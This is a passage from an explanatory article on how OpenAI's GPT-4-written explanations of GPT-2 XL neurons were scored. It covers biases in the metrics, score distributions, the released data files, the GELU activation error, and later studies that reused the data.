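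EleutherAI discusses a feature, similar to the "don't stop" neuron, that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall (the share of actual firings it predicts) but low precision (the share of predicted firings that occur), because most uses of "stop" don't activate the feature. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has the opposite problem, since it misses every "won't stop". EleutherAI concludes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall. A simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation, because the top excerpts are full of "don't stop" and the random ones may contain no "stop" at all.

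Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by basing the test sentences on the explanation rather than drawing them from the corpus. If the explanation mentions 2000 and 2001, about half the sentences written to test it should contain "2001", however rare that year is in ordinary text. They measured an average precision of 0.64 on explanations that OpenAI had scored at 0.8 or more.

### Testing the metrics themselves

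The years example could be a special case. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for a more general answer by testing the measures researchers use to grade explanations. They noticed that nearly all of these measures compare two lists. One contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records whether the explanation's concept is present in that input, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or a model. OpenAI's simulated activations are a list of the second kind. The measures differ mainly in how they turn the two lists into a number, and the researchers compared 18 ways of doing this, including those used in 19 earlier studies.

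They introduce the problem with a neuron that is active on pets, and six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible explanations get these grades:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union is the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is the only one of the three measures that picks out "pet", because recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal" and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat".

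A very common way to test an explanation, at least for image models, is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the explanation fits them. If it fits 18 of 20, it scores 90%. This score is the explanation's recall, the share of strong activations it covers. Inputs that don't activate the neuron aren't counted, so the explanation "animal" loses no points for a bear that doesn't activate the neuron.

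Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks, both of which start with correct labels for where the concept is present. In the missing labels test, they delete each label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A sensible measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass a test, a measure's score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. This requirement applied both to real units from vision and language models and to ideal units whose activations match a concept exactly.

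Only five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Grade drops with missing labels | Grade drops with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
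| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Pearson correlation works well as a score because it handles rare events. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in a thousand, and the explanation predicts all of these activations but also produces an equal number of false alarms. Accuracy, the share of tokens that the explanation gets right, only falls from 100% to 99.9%, because the explanation is still right about nearly all the inactive tokens. Those tokens hardly affect the correlation. When activity is rare, both means are close to zero, so a token with two zeros has a product of deviations close to zero. The false alarms therefore reduce the correlation from 1 to about 0.71. Spearman correlation loses this advantage because it replaces each value with its rank, so the order of thousands of near-zero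 values decides most of the result.

The same formula often fails to penalize extra labels when the sample combines top and random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, and extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of real units and 43.6% of ideal ones. Huang and colleagues' calculation explains why. If a concept occurs in 0.1% of inputs, doubling its labels adds false ones to another 0.1%, so the chance that any of the 25 random inputs has a false label is about 2.5%. Few of the top inputs can gain a false label, because most of them already have the label. As more of the sample comes from top inputs, the correlation behaves more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why OpenAI explanations with very high scores had relatively low F1-scores when Huang and colleagues tested them.

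A separate experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took units whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and scored each one against many explanations, only one of which was correct. They measured how reliably the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Pearson correlation over uniformly sampled inputs was the best measure, at 0.877. On a top-and-random sample, its result was 0.661, slightly worse than recall alone at 0.672.

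These percentages don't transfer directly to OpenAI's scores. OpenAI used five excerpts of each kind rather than 25 inputs, and GPT-4's predictions contain errors, while the sanity checks use known labels. The checks also delete labels at random, which removes about half the labels from the top inputs, whereas an explanation that covers only a neuron's strongest trigger misses nothing in the top excerpts. The top-and-random score therefore penalizes narrow explanations less than you would expect from the 87.8% figure, particularly for polysemantic neurons. The direction of the bias still carries over, so a high top-and-random score is decent evidence that an explanation covers a neuron's strongest activations, but much weaker evidence that the neuron is inactive on other text.

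Oversampling the top excerpts is fine as long as the score corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models with importance sampling. It chooses informative inputs more often, then reduces the weight of each in proportion, so an input that is 100 times as likely to be drawn counts for a hundredth as much. This estimated the correlation over the whole dataset about as accurately as uniform sampling, with roughly a thirtieth of the labels. The best version of the method needs an easily obtained guess at where the concept occurs, but choosing inputs by activation alone was also much better than uniform sampling.

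The same correction wouldn't fix a score based on ten excerpts. The five top excerpts represent only a handful of the tens of thousands in OpenAI's sample, while the five random ones represent nearly all the rest. A properly weighted score would depend almost entirely on the random five, in which the neuron may never be active. A corrected score would need more excerpts, including many with activations between the two extremes.

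## What scores the 307,200 neurons received

The explanation of a typical GPT-2 XL neuron predicts very little of what the neuron does. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) re-analysed 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found a mean score of 0.160 and a median of 0.099. The standard error of the mean is 0.010, so the mean for the whole model is probably between 0.14 and 0.18. Chen also recalculated all 400 scores from GPT-4's stored predictions and got the same numbers as OpenAI.

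Chen's figures are top-and-random scores, so half of the test excerpts are ones where the neuron is most active. Even on this favourable text, the simulation accounts for less than 1% of the variance for half the neurons. High scores are rare:

| Score | Neurons that reach it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | half of a sample of 400 | Chen |
| 0.718 | about 1.5%, or some 4,600 | Atkinson and Feucht |
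| 0.8 | over 1,000, or about 0.3% | OpenAI |
| 0.8 | about 1,700, or about 0.55% | Huang and colleagues |

The last two rows use the same threshold, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why their count is higher. "Over 1,000" could describe 1,700, but it would be an understatement. By either count, at most about one neuron in 180 has an explanation that scores at least 0.8.

The mean score is 0.06 higher than the median because some neurons score much better than the rest. The top 1.5% of neurons raise the mean by only about 0.01, so most of the difference must come from neurons with middling scores, roughly between 0.2 and 0.7.

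### How much a score of 0.16 is worth

A mean of 0.16 is low, but it reflects more than noise. Chen shuffled the explanations for the same 400 neurons, so that each neuron had another's, and gave them to a newer simulator, a commercial model called Jev. The mean score was 0.017.

Chen also beat GPT-4 without reading any explanation. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, so Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every token in the others. This rule had a mean score of 0.227 and beat GPT-4's simulation on 287 of the 400 neurons.

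The rule works because the top excerpts contain most of the activity. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for six tokens in each top excerpt and none in the random ones. The rule then scores 0.22, even though it is wrong about 290 of the 320 tokens it marks as active.

GPT-4 didn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this rule. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, which biases its score slightly upward. Still, picking out the right excerpts scores higher than the average explanation, even without identifying which words in them matter.

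Individual scores may also be less reliable than they look. Lee and colleagues classed neurons with published scores above 0.35 as more interpretable. They picked 480 of these at random, had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's original prompt, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. The new scores averaged only 0.228, compared with 0.121 for 480 neurons drawn from the whole model.

The weaker simulator probably explains part of this drop. But it lowered the average score for ordinary neurons by only about a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12, while the selected neurons' scores fell by at least a third. Some of the original scores above 0.35 were probably high by chance, since each depends on one explanation and ten excerpts. Lee and colleagues also mention that the published explanations were refined further, which may have raised their scores.

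### Scores by layer

Atkinson and Feucht describe the neurons' scores as quite low in general and lower still in later layers. Lee and colleagues report that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. An even spread would put about 21 of them in each of the 48 layers.

Atkinson and Feucht also give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. That is close to the average for the whole model, although layer 10 is less than a quarter of the way through it. If scores decline continuously, they must drop steeply in the first few layers and more gently afterwards. But one layer's average is weak evidence of how scores change across layers.

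Scores probably decline in later layers because those layers respond to more complicated things. Pichat and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which found that early layers were more sensitive to the form of individual words, while later layers were more sensitive to meaning and to properties of whole sentences, such as tense and whether a verb is active or passive. A simulator can check a word's form one token at a time. When a neuron responds to the meaning of a sentence, it's much harder to predict which token it will activate on.

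Huang and colleagues give an example of how the same explanation could be adequate in one layer and poor in another. A neuron in the first layer might detect numbers, while one in a middle layer might compare two numbers. GPT-4 could describe both as responding to "numerical values". For the second neuron, the simulator would predict activity on every number, including those that aren't being compared.

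Atkinson and Feucht report that scores also got worse in later layers with SASC, a 2023 method by Singh and colleagues that scores an explanation by generating new text to fit it. Singh and colleagues applied SASC to BERT, a different language model, and to combinations of units rather than single neurons.

### Comparing a sentence with a table of tokens

OpenAI compared GPT-4's explanations, layer by layer, with a much cruder way of predicting activations, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as a lookup table of a neuron's average activation on each token. To predict the neuron's activations on an excerpt, you look up the average for each token. The surrounding text makes no difference, so "stop" gets the same value in "don't stop" as in "bus stop".

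No other prediction from the token alone can do better on the text that supplied the averages. On that text, the table's correlation with the real activations is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_v N_v(\bar a_v-\bar a)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of times token $v$ occurs, $\bar a_v$ is the neuron's mean activation on it, and $\bar a$ is the mean over all tokens. The fraction under the root is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tokens. The rest comes from the same token's activation varying from place to place, which only context can explain. Chen proves the same formula for excerpts in place of tokens.

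Suppose a neuron responds to a single, fairly rare word, always with the same strength, but only on a share $p$ of the word's occurrences. The formula then reduces to $\eta \approx \sqrt{p}$:

| Share of the word's occurrences that activate the neuron | Score of the lookup table |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.10 |

An explanation that names both the word and the right context would score 1 in every row if the simulator applied it perfectly. The table shows the scores that an explanation naming only the word would get.

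These figures are for ordinary text. In the top excerpts for the "don't stop" neuron, however, $p$ is close to 1, so on a sample of top and random excerpts the table can score almost as well as an explanation that describes the context.

OpenAI's comparison included a third set of scores, for explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the top entries in each neuron's lookup table instead of from excerpts. If a table had high averages for "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", for example, GPT-4 could summarise them as "days of the week". If the table scores higher than this summary, something was lost in turning the list into a phrase and then simulating the neuron from that phrase. If the ordinary explanation scores higher than the summary, the excerpts must have given GPT-4 useful information about context.

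The table should do best in the first layers, where the residual stream still mostly holds information about the current token. It should do worse later, after attention has brought in more from the rest of the text. A sentence can describe that context, so it has the most to add in the later layers, but GPT-4's explanations also get worse there.

When the table scores as high as the sentence, the sentence has captured nothing useful about context. If both scores are high, the neuron responds to particular words, and the sentence is a good short description of them. If both are low, the neuron probably depends on context that GPT-4 failed to describe. A tie near 0.1 is therefore a failure of the explanation, not evidence that the neuron responds only to single tokens.

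A sentence that scores the same as the table is still far shorter. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the tables for all 307,200 neurons would contain about 15 billion numbers, ten times as many as GPT-2 XL has parameters. That is too many to serve as an explanation of the model. Many of the averages would also be unreliable, because rare tokens occur only a few times even in a sample of millions.

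### Larger models score worse

OpenAI also applied its method to subject models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht write that explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

That suggestion works only if a layer's difficulty depends on how many layers come before it. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48, so if layer 30 is hard to explain because 29 layers precede it, then GPT-2 XL has many hard layers and GPT-2 Small has none. But if difficulty depends on the fraction of the model's layers that come before, both models have the same mix of easy and hard layers, and their average scores should be similar. The effect of size would then need another explanation. For instance, larger models predict text better, and their neurons may rely more on context at every depth.

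### What the explanations say

Huang and colleagues looked for common concepts in the explanations and found six that cover about 80,000 of them, or 27%:

| Concept | Share of explanations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | 40,000 |
| Verbs | 9% | 28,000 |
| Locations | 4% | 12,000 |
| Names of people | 1% | 3,000 |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | 900 |
| Plural forms | 0.1% | 300 |

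Huang and colleagues wanted concepts they could build experiments around, so this isn't a full survey of the data. It also describes GPT-4's explanations, which may not match what the neurons do. Most of these explanations presumably score as badly as the rest, so it would be rash to conclude that GPT-2 XL has 40,000 neurons for numbers.

More than 30% of the explanations, or over 92,000, contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues quote "mentions of pizza and related food items" and ask whether this includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another explanation, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", could mean words that begin with those two letters or anything with a negative prefix, including "un" and "non".

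GPT-4 may have copied this phrase from OpenAI's default prompt, where it appears in two of the three sample explanations. Some of the vagueness in the dataset could therefore come from the prompt rather than the neurons.

Explanations that give a broad category followed by a narrower one cause similar trouble. Huang and colleagues' examples include "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" and "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". The first leaves unclear whether the neuron activates at all on question marks. The simulator must still predict a number, and a middle value will be wrong if the neuron responds fully to question marks or not at all.

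### High scores and interesting neurons

The explanations that score at least 0.8 are mostly about groups of words. These are some that Huang and colleagues sampled:

- "days of the week"
- "years, specifically four-digit years"
- "color-related words"
- "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities"
- "the word 'most' and words related to comparison"
- "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots"

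OpenAI says that most of its well-explained neurons are "not very interesting". A lookup table could represent several of the examples above nearly as well as the written explanation does, because a word like "Wednesday" or "themselves" means much the same thing in any context. This also fits with most of the top thousand neurons being in early layers. The Linux and robots explanation is less tidy and might describe two unrelated triggers.

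OpenAI also reports many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. Its researchers found a number of these themselves, with help from the lookup table. Bills and colleagues credit Dan Mossing with finding many non-trivial neurons, including "simile" neurons, by comparing neurons to token baselines. If a neuron's behaviour differs greatly from what its table predicts, the neuron probably depends on context, so researchers can use the comparison to choose which of the 307,200 to examine by hand.

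Steven Bills found the pattern break neuron, which responds when a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 5 breaks its pattern. A table of the neuron's average activation on each token would be almost useless for predicting it. The neuron is active on "5" here because "4" should have come next, but "5" also appears in prices, dates and football scores, so the neuron's average activation on "5" would be close to zero. The explanation "numbers" would be poor too, since the neuron is inactive on most numbers. To simulate the neuron correctly, GPT-4 would have to work out the pattern in each excerpt and identify where the sequence breaks it.

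Pichat and colleagues list several others from OpenAI's paper. One responds to "had" only in hypothetical contexts, where things could have gone differently. It would be active in "if she had left earlier" and inactive in "she had a car". Others respond to repeated tokens, to truncated or strange words, or to particular words only at the beginning of a text. (Pichat and colleagues describe the simile neuron as responding to expressions of certainty or confidence, which is hard to square with its name.)

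One neuron on their list is active when the next token is likely to be "from". This neuron is difficult for GPT-4 to explain because the tokens on which it is active, which could include "away", "different" and "suffering", may have little in common. GPT-4 would need to look at what follows each of them. Bills and colleagues' credits list experiments with "next token explanations", which suggests that the team tried to handle such neurons separately.

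*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) looks for context-sensitive neurons using the weights of GPT-2 Small, without starting from excerpts. It studies how the model represents properties spread over a whole passage, such as its style, its subject or whether it is in Commonwealth or American English. A neuron that tracks the variety of English could be active on "the" in one article and inactive on "the" in another. The only sign of the variety might be a "colour" many sentences earlier, outside the 64 tokens that GPT-4 would have received.

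## The released data, its contents and its known error

OpenAI published the data behind these scores along with the paper, so anyone can look up a neuron and see what GPT-4 wrote about it and predicted from that. OpenAI's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists five files for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, or about 1.5 million files in total:

| File | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Excerpts with the neuron's activation on every token, plus basic statistics | Which text activates the neuron, and how strongly? |
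| Explanations | GPT-4's explanation, the simulations and the scores | What did GPT-4 write, and how well did it predict the activations? |
| Related neurons | The strongest positive and negative connections to neurons in other layers | Which neurons feed this one, and which does it feed? |
| Tokens by activation | The tokens with the highest average activations | Which words is it most active on? |
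| Tokens by weight | The tokens with the most positive and negative input and output weights | Which words push it up or down, and which next words does it favour? |

Each file is named by layer and neuron number, so the explanation for the citation neuron (layer 5, neuron 131) is in `explanations/5/131.jsonl`.

### Inside one neuron's record

The activation file has the top excerpts, a completely random sample, and excerpts from several quantiles, or bands, of the activation ranking. The quantile excerpts are particularly useful for checking an explanation because they can show a weaker trigger that the top excerpts miss, like the cooking instructions in the earlier example.

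The explanation file has the phrase that GPT-4 wrote and, for each test excerpt:

- the tokens and the neuron's real activations on them
- the simulator's prediction for each token
- the possible values behind each prediction, with their probabilities
- the correlation between real and simulated activations on that excerpt alone

The probabilities show how uncertain each prediction is. A prediction of 5 could mean that GPT-4 put most of the probability on 5, or that it split the probability between 0 and 10. The file also has the pooled correlation, which is the explanation score. If the score is undefined, for instance because every simulated value is the same, the code can leave it blank.

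The format has room for two other scores. One is R², the share of variance that the simulation accounts for without any further rescaling. The other is based on absolute errors:

$$1-\frac{\sum_t |a_t-\hat{s}_t|}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

R² and the absolute-error score both depend on the size of the predictions. In the earlier example, the activations are 0, 0, 9, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0 and the predictions are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0. Dividing the predictions by 10 leaves the correlation at 0.98, but R² falls from 0.97 to −0.12 and the absolute-error score from 0.82 to 0.09. These two scores therefore make sense only after converting the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions to the scale of the real activations.

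The file of tokens with high average activations lists only the top entries of the lookup table that OpenAI used as a baseline, so it isn't enough to recalculate the baseline's scores.

OpenAI also published a viewer, which Cammarata and Saunders built, for browsing activations and explanations without handling the files. The README links to four lists of neurons that the team found interesting. One covers neurons sensitive to truncated text, and another covers neurons with high random-only scores, which OpenAI labels "possibly monosemantic?".

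### Connections between neurons

The explanations describe only the text that activates a neuron. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences. Its top excerpts would look the same in both cases. The two weight-based files, which OpenAI calculated from GPT-2 XL's weights alone, give some evidence about a neuron's effect on later layers.

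For a neuron $A$ and a neuron $B$ in a later layer, the connection strength is

$$c_{AB} = \sum_{i=1}^{1600} w_{out,i}^{A}\; g_i\; w_{in,i}^{B}$$

Here $w_{out,i}^{A}$ is how much $A$ adds to the $i$-th number in the residual stream per unit of activation, and $w_{in,i}^{B}$ is $B$'s weight on that number. The normalisation step before $B$'s layer multiplies each number by a learned factor $g_i$. If $A$ writes mostly to the numbers that $B$ reads, and the signs match, $c_{AB}$ is large and positive. If the signs are opposite, $c_{AB}$ is negative and $A$ suppresses $B$.

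Suppose the vectors had three numbers instead of 1,600, with $A$'s output weights being 2, −1 and −1, the factors 1, 1 and 0.5, and $B$'s input weights 1, 0.5 and −2. Multiplying the three values in each position gives 2, −0.5 and 1, which add up to a connection strength of 2.5. If $A$'s activation is 4, its contribution to the sum that $B$ passes through GELU is 4 × 2.5 = 10, before one further division.

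That division is the first thing the formula leaves out. The normalisation step also divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which changes from token to token, so the same connection has a stronger effect on some tokens than on others. The step subtracts the mean as well, which the formula also omits. (In the example this makes no difference, because $A$'s output weights add up to zero.)

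More seriously, the formula covers only the direct route from $A$ to $B$ on a single token. $A$ can also affect $B$ through neurons in the layers between them, or through attention, which can carry $A$'s output to a later token. The formula also doesn't account for how often the neurons are active. A connection of 2.5 hardly matters if $A$ is almost never active, or if $B$'s input stays so far below zero that GELU's output barely changes.

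GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, so OpenAI released only each neuron's strongest connections. Bills and colleagues credit Cammarata with finding some interesting connections.

The token weights use the same arithmetic. In these formulas $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the vector of 1,600 numbers with which the model represents it:

$$\text{input weight} = \sum_{i} e_{t,i}\; g_i\; w_{in,i} \qquad\quad \text{output weight} = \sum_{i} w_{out,i}\; g^{final}_i\; e_{t,i}$$

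The input weight measures how strongly the token's embedding increases the neuron's activation. The output weight measures how much the neuron directly raises that token's chance of coming next. The same embedding appears in both because GPT-2 also uses it to turn the final residual stream into predictions, after a last normalisation with its own factors $g^{final}_i$.

The input weights should be most informative in the first layers, before attention and other neurons have changed the residual stream much. Even there they miss context, because a neuron like the comma neuron, which is active on the token after a comma, gets information about the comma through attention, so the comma's input weight needn't be high. The output weights should be most informative in the last layers, where little later computation can change the neuron's effect. They are the obvious weights to check for the neuron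 that is active when "from" is likely to come next. They could also help with the full-stop neuron, since capitalised words should be high on its output list if it directly promotes capital letters.

### The GPT-2 Small release

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI added activations and explanations for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. It didn't add the related neurons or tokens.

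OpenAI warned in the README against comparing the GPT-2 XL scores with those for GPT-2 Small, because it had used a slightly different method for the smaller model. It didn't say what had changed, but changes in the procedure can easily shift the scores, as Lee and colleagues' lower averages with a weaker simulator suggest. A modest gap between the two models could therefore come entirely from the method. OpenAI's finding that larger models score worse comes from separate experiments on the size of the subject model, not from these two datasets.

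### The GELU error

On 30 August 2023, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models incorrectly, both for the paper and for the datasets. It had used an optimised version of GELU instead of the one GPT-2 was trained with. OpenAI described the model's behaviour as very similar with either version, but the activations were slightly wrong. It measured the differences in GPT-2 Small:

| Percentile | Difference from the correct activation | As a share of an activation of 2 |
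|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 0.0090 | 0.5% |
| 90th | 0.0252 | 1.3% |
| 99th | 0.0839 | 4.2% |
| 99.9th | 0.1736 | 8.7% |

An activation of 2 is a reasonable reference point, because the example neurons in *Neuropsychology of AI* from the first two layers of GPT-2 XL have average activations between about 1 and 3.4 on the tokens that activate them most.

OpenAI didn't name the optimised version of GELU it used. A common fast substitute is $z$ divided by $1+e^{-1.702z}$, which always stays within about 0.02 of the original for the same input. If OpenAI used something similar, the larger differences must have built up over several layers, because small errors in each layer change the residual stream and so slightly alter the inputs to the next layer's neurons.

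The percentiles allow a rough estimate of the effect on an explanation score. If every difference is as large as its percentile band allows, and the top 0.1% are left aside, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.035. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on 5% of the scored tokens and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44. Errors unrelated to the real or simulated activations would then multiply the score by

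$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(0.035/0.44)^2}} \approx 0.997$$

An explanation that should have scored 0.800 would score 0.797. The effect is larger for neurons with weak activations. If the neuron's activation reached only 0.2, errors of the same size would lower a score of 0.80 to 0.62. The errors can also distort random-only scores when the neuron is inactive throughout the excerpts, but those scores were already mostly noise.

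The estimate uses GPT-2 Small's errors. OpenAI gave no figures for GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers in which differences can build up. The errors would have to be about four times larger to lower the example neuron's score by even 5%, so the mistake is very unlikely to be why most explanations scored poorly. The high scores are still meaningful because GPT-4's predictions matched the activations that OpenAI recorded, but all the scores describe a slightly altered GPT-2 XL.

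The error matters more for anyone who reruns GPT-2 XL and expects to reproduce the released activations exactly. Chen's recalculation of 400 scores couldn't have revealed it, since both the real and the simulated activations came from OpenAI's data. The repository has code for writing, simulating and scoring explanations, but its README mentions no code for recording the activations, the step where the error occurred, and no corrected dataset.

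### Who used the data

Much of the later research on these explanations started from the released files. Lee and colleagues used them to test new prompts, and Huang and colleagues used them to audit high-scoring explanations.

Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) made the data easier to browse by building *DeepDecipher*, a website and an API that provide OpenAI's explanations and scores for both GPT-2 models alongside passages from Neuroscope. These passages are 1,024 tokens long, so they can show context that OpenAI's 64-token excerpts cut off. However, Garde and colleagues acknowledge that the passages have the same bias towards strong activations as OpenAI's top excerpts.

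Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for GPT-2 Small's neurons. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, says the site used OpenAI's data and code, with informal advice from Saunders. It soon became a game in which players wrote explanations and a language model scored them. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. You would expect about half if the players and GPT-4 were equally good, though players could read existing explanations before writing their own.

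Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers. Neuronpedia now uses its version of OpenAI's prompt mostly to explain sparse-autoencoder features, and its explainer models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI also reused its record format for neurons to store the activations of its GPT-2 Small autoencoder features, according to its *Sparse autoencoder for GPT2 small*.

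Pichat and colleagues used the data to study neurons as categories, using ideas from cognitive psychology. A category's members are the tokens that activate the neuron, and a higher average activation means stronger membership. For each of the 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL's first two layers, they ranked the 100 tokens with the highest average activations and measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and that of the next token in the ranking. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

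Tokens next to each other in the ranking were often unrelated. One neuron in layer 1 is about equally active on "tobacco" and "Croatia", and on "Denmark" and "vanilla". Its other tokens include "whiskey", "alcohol", "Switzerland" and "Finland", so it seems to respond to both indulgences and European countries. The average similarity between neighbouring tokens was 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second.

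In a follow-up, Pichat and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens became more alike towards the top of the ranking, where the average similarity peaked at 0.48 and 0.55. This fits the concern that a neuron's strongest activations give too narrow a picture of what it responds to. But the trend is weak for individual neurons. The rank correlation between activation and similarity averaged only 0.10 in the first layer and 0.13 in the second, and was statistically significant for 33% and 40% of neurons, respectively.

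The method also covers only two of 48 layers, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging each token's activation removes the effect of context. Embedding similarity is a crude measure of whether two words belong together, because a neuron for words that follow "get" could be coherent and still score low. The first study compared its averages with a threshold of 0.5 rather than with random pairs of tokens, so it's hard to tell how low 0.38 is. The group has continued the series, and *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) cites several later papers on how neurons form categories.

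### Whether the files are still available

The files are probably still online, because they share a cloud storage container with Bills and colleagues' paper, which was still available there in June 2026. Chen's 2026 re-analysis also used the released explanations, although Chen may have worked from an earlier download.

Getting the data can take some effort. OpenAI warned in the README that its code may fail with an error about missing credentials, and said that signing up for an account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, might fix it. When Ecosyste.ms indexed the repository in autumn 2024, it had 15 open issues and no changes since 6 March.

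Neuronpedia isn't a full substitute. In 2026, its page for the first neuron in GPT-2 Small had two explanations, no scores and no activations. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation was about names of people or places. GPT-5's was about one NBA player, along with repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. These may be a broad and a narrow reading of the same excerpts, but a visitor can't check without the activations.

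## How far better prompts, revisions and stronger models raise the scores

The low scores might be due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons. GPT-4 could have written poor explanations, or written good ones and then failed to apply them as the simulator. OpenAI and later researchers tested this by replacing GPT-4 with people or other models and by changing what GPT-4 was given.

### Explanations from people

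OpenAI had contractors write explanations too. According to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.15 on average and the human ones scored 0.18. The GPT-4 average is close to the mean of 0.160 that Chen found in the released data.

People's explanations scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's. When a neuron's score rises from 0.15 to 0.18, the share of its variance accounted for rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. If bad explanations from GPT-4 were the main reason for the low scores, people should have scored much higher. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a person who looks only at a neuron's top excerpts will miss its weaker triggers, as GPT-4 does.

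GPT-4 clearly failed to explain some neurons well. It explained one neuron in the slides as "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. A person explained the same neuron as responding to a misspelling earlier in the text. For the pattern break neuron, GPT-4 wrote "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions". In both cases GPT-4 listed the kinds of token on which the neuron was active, while a person worked out what had happened just before those tokens.

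Atkinson and Feucht report that scores improve slowly as the explainer grows. Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI's original prompt on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator throughout. GPT-3.5's explanations averaged 0.096 and GPT-4's averaged 0.121, though the two models explained different samples, of 20 and 10 neurons per layer respectively. EleutherAI later found that language models' explanations of sparse-autoencoder features were similar to people's, so the advantage people had in writing explanations may since have disappeared.

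### How much a better simulator could add

A weak simulator would lower the scores of human explanations too, so comparison with the human baseline can't rule out the simulator as a cause of low scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators were better but still did worse than people.

A rough calculation shows how bad the simulator would have to be to explain the results. Imagine a perfect reader who predicts exactly what an explanation implies. If GPT-4's departures from this reader are unrelated to the neuron's real activations, then

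$$\rho = r\,\rho^{*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the score that the explanation received, $\rho^{*}$ is the score it would get with the perfect reader, and $r$ is the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the perfect reader's. For an explanation that scored 0.15:

| Correlation between GPT-4 and a perfect reader | Score with the perfect reader |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |

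A typical explanation could be even fairly good only if GPT-4 were a very poor simulator, sharing just 9% of its variance with a perfect reader. GPT-4 must have done better than that on the best explanations. A score of 0.8 requires $r$, its correlation with the perfect reader, to be at least 0.8, because $\rho^{*}$, the perfect reader's own score, can't exceed 1.

But those explanations are mostly easy to apply, like "days of the week". GPT-4 was probably much worse at simulating neurons that depend on context, such as the pattern break neuron. The formula also assumes that each explanation has one correct reading, but a phrase like "movies, characters, and entertainment" can be read in more than one way.

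In one of the slides' successful examples, GPT-4 explained a neuron as "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". The explanation looks sensible but scored 0.42, and the score alone doesn't show what is wrong with it. The simulator may have given high values to "executed" in "executed properly", where the neuron responds only to "properly", or the neuron may ignore many words that fit the explanation.

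When Lee and colleagues switched to a weaker simulator, the average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.16 to 0.12. If a simulator better than GPT-4 raised the average by the same ratio, it would reach about 0.21. That is a guess, but it suggests that even a substantially better simulator would leave most neurons with low scores.

### Revising explanations against counterexamples

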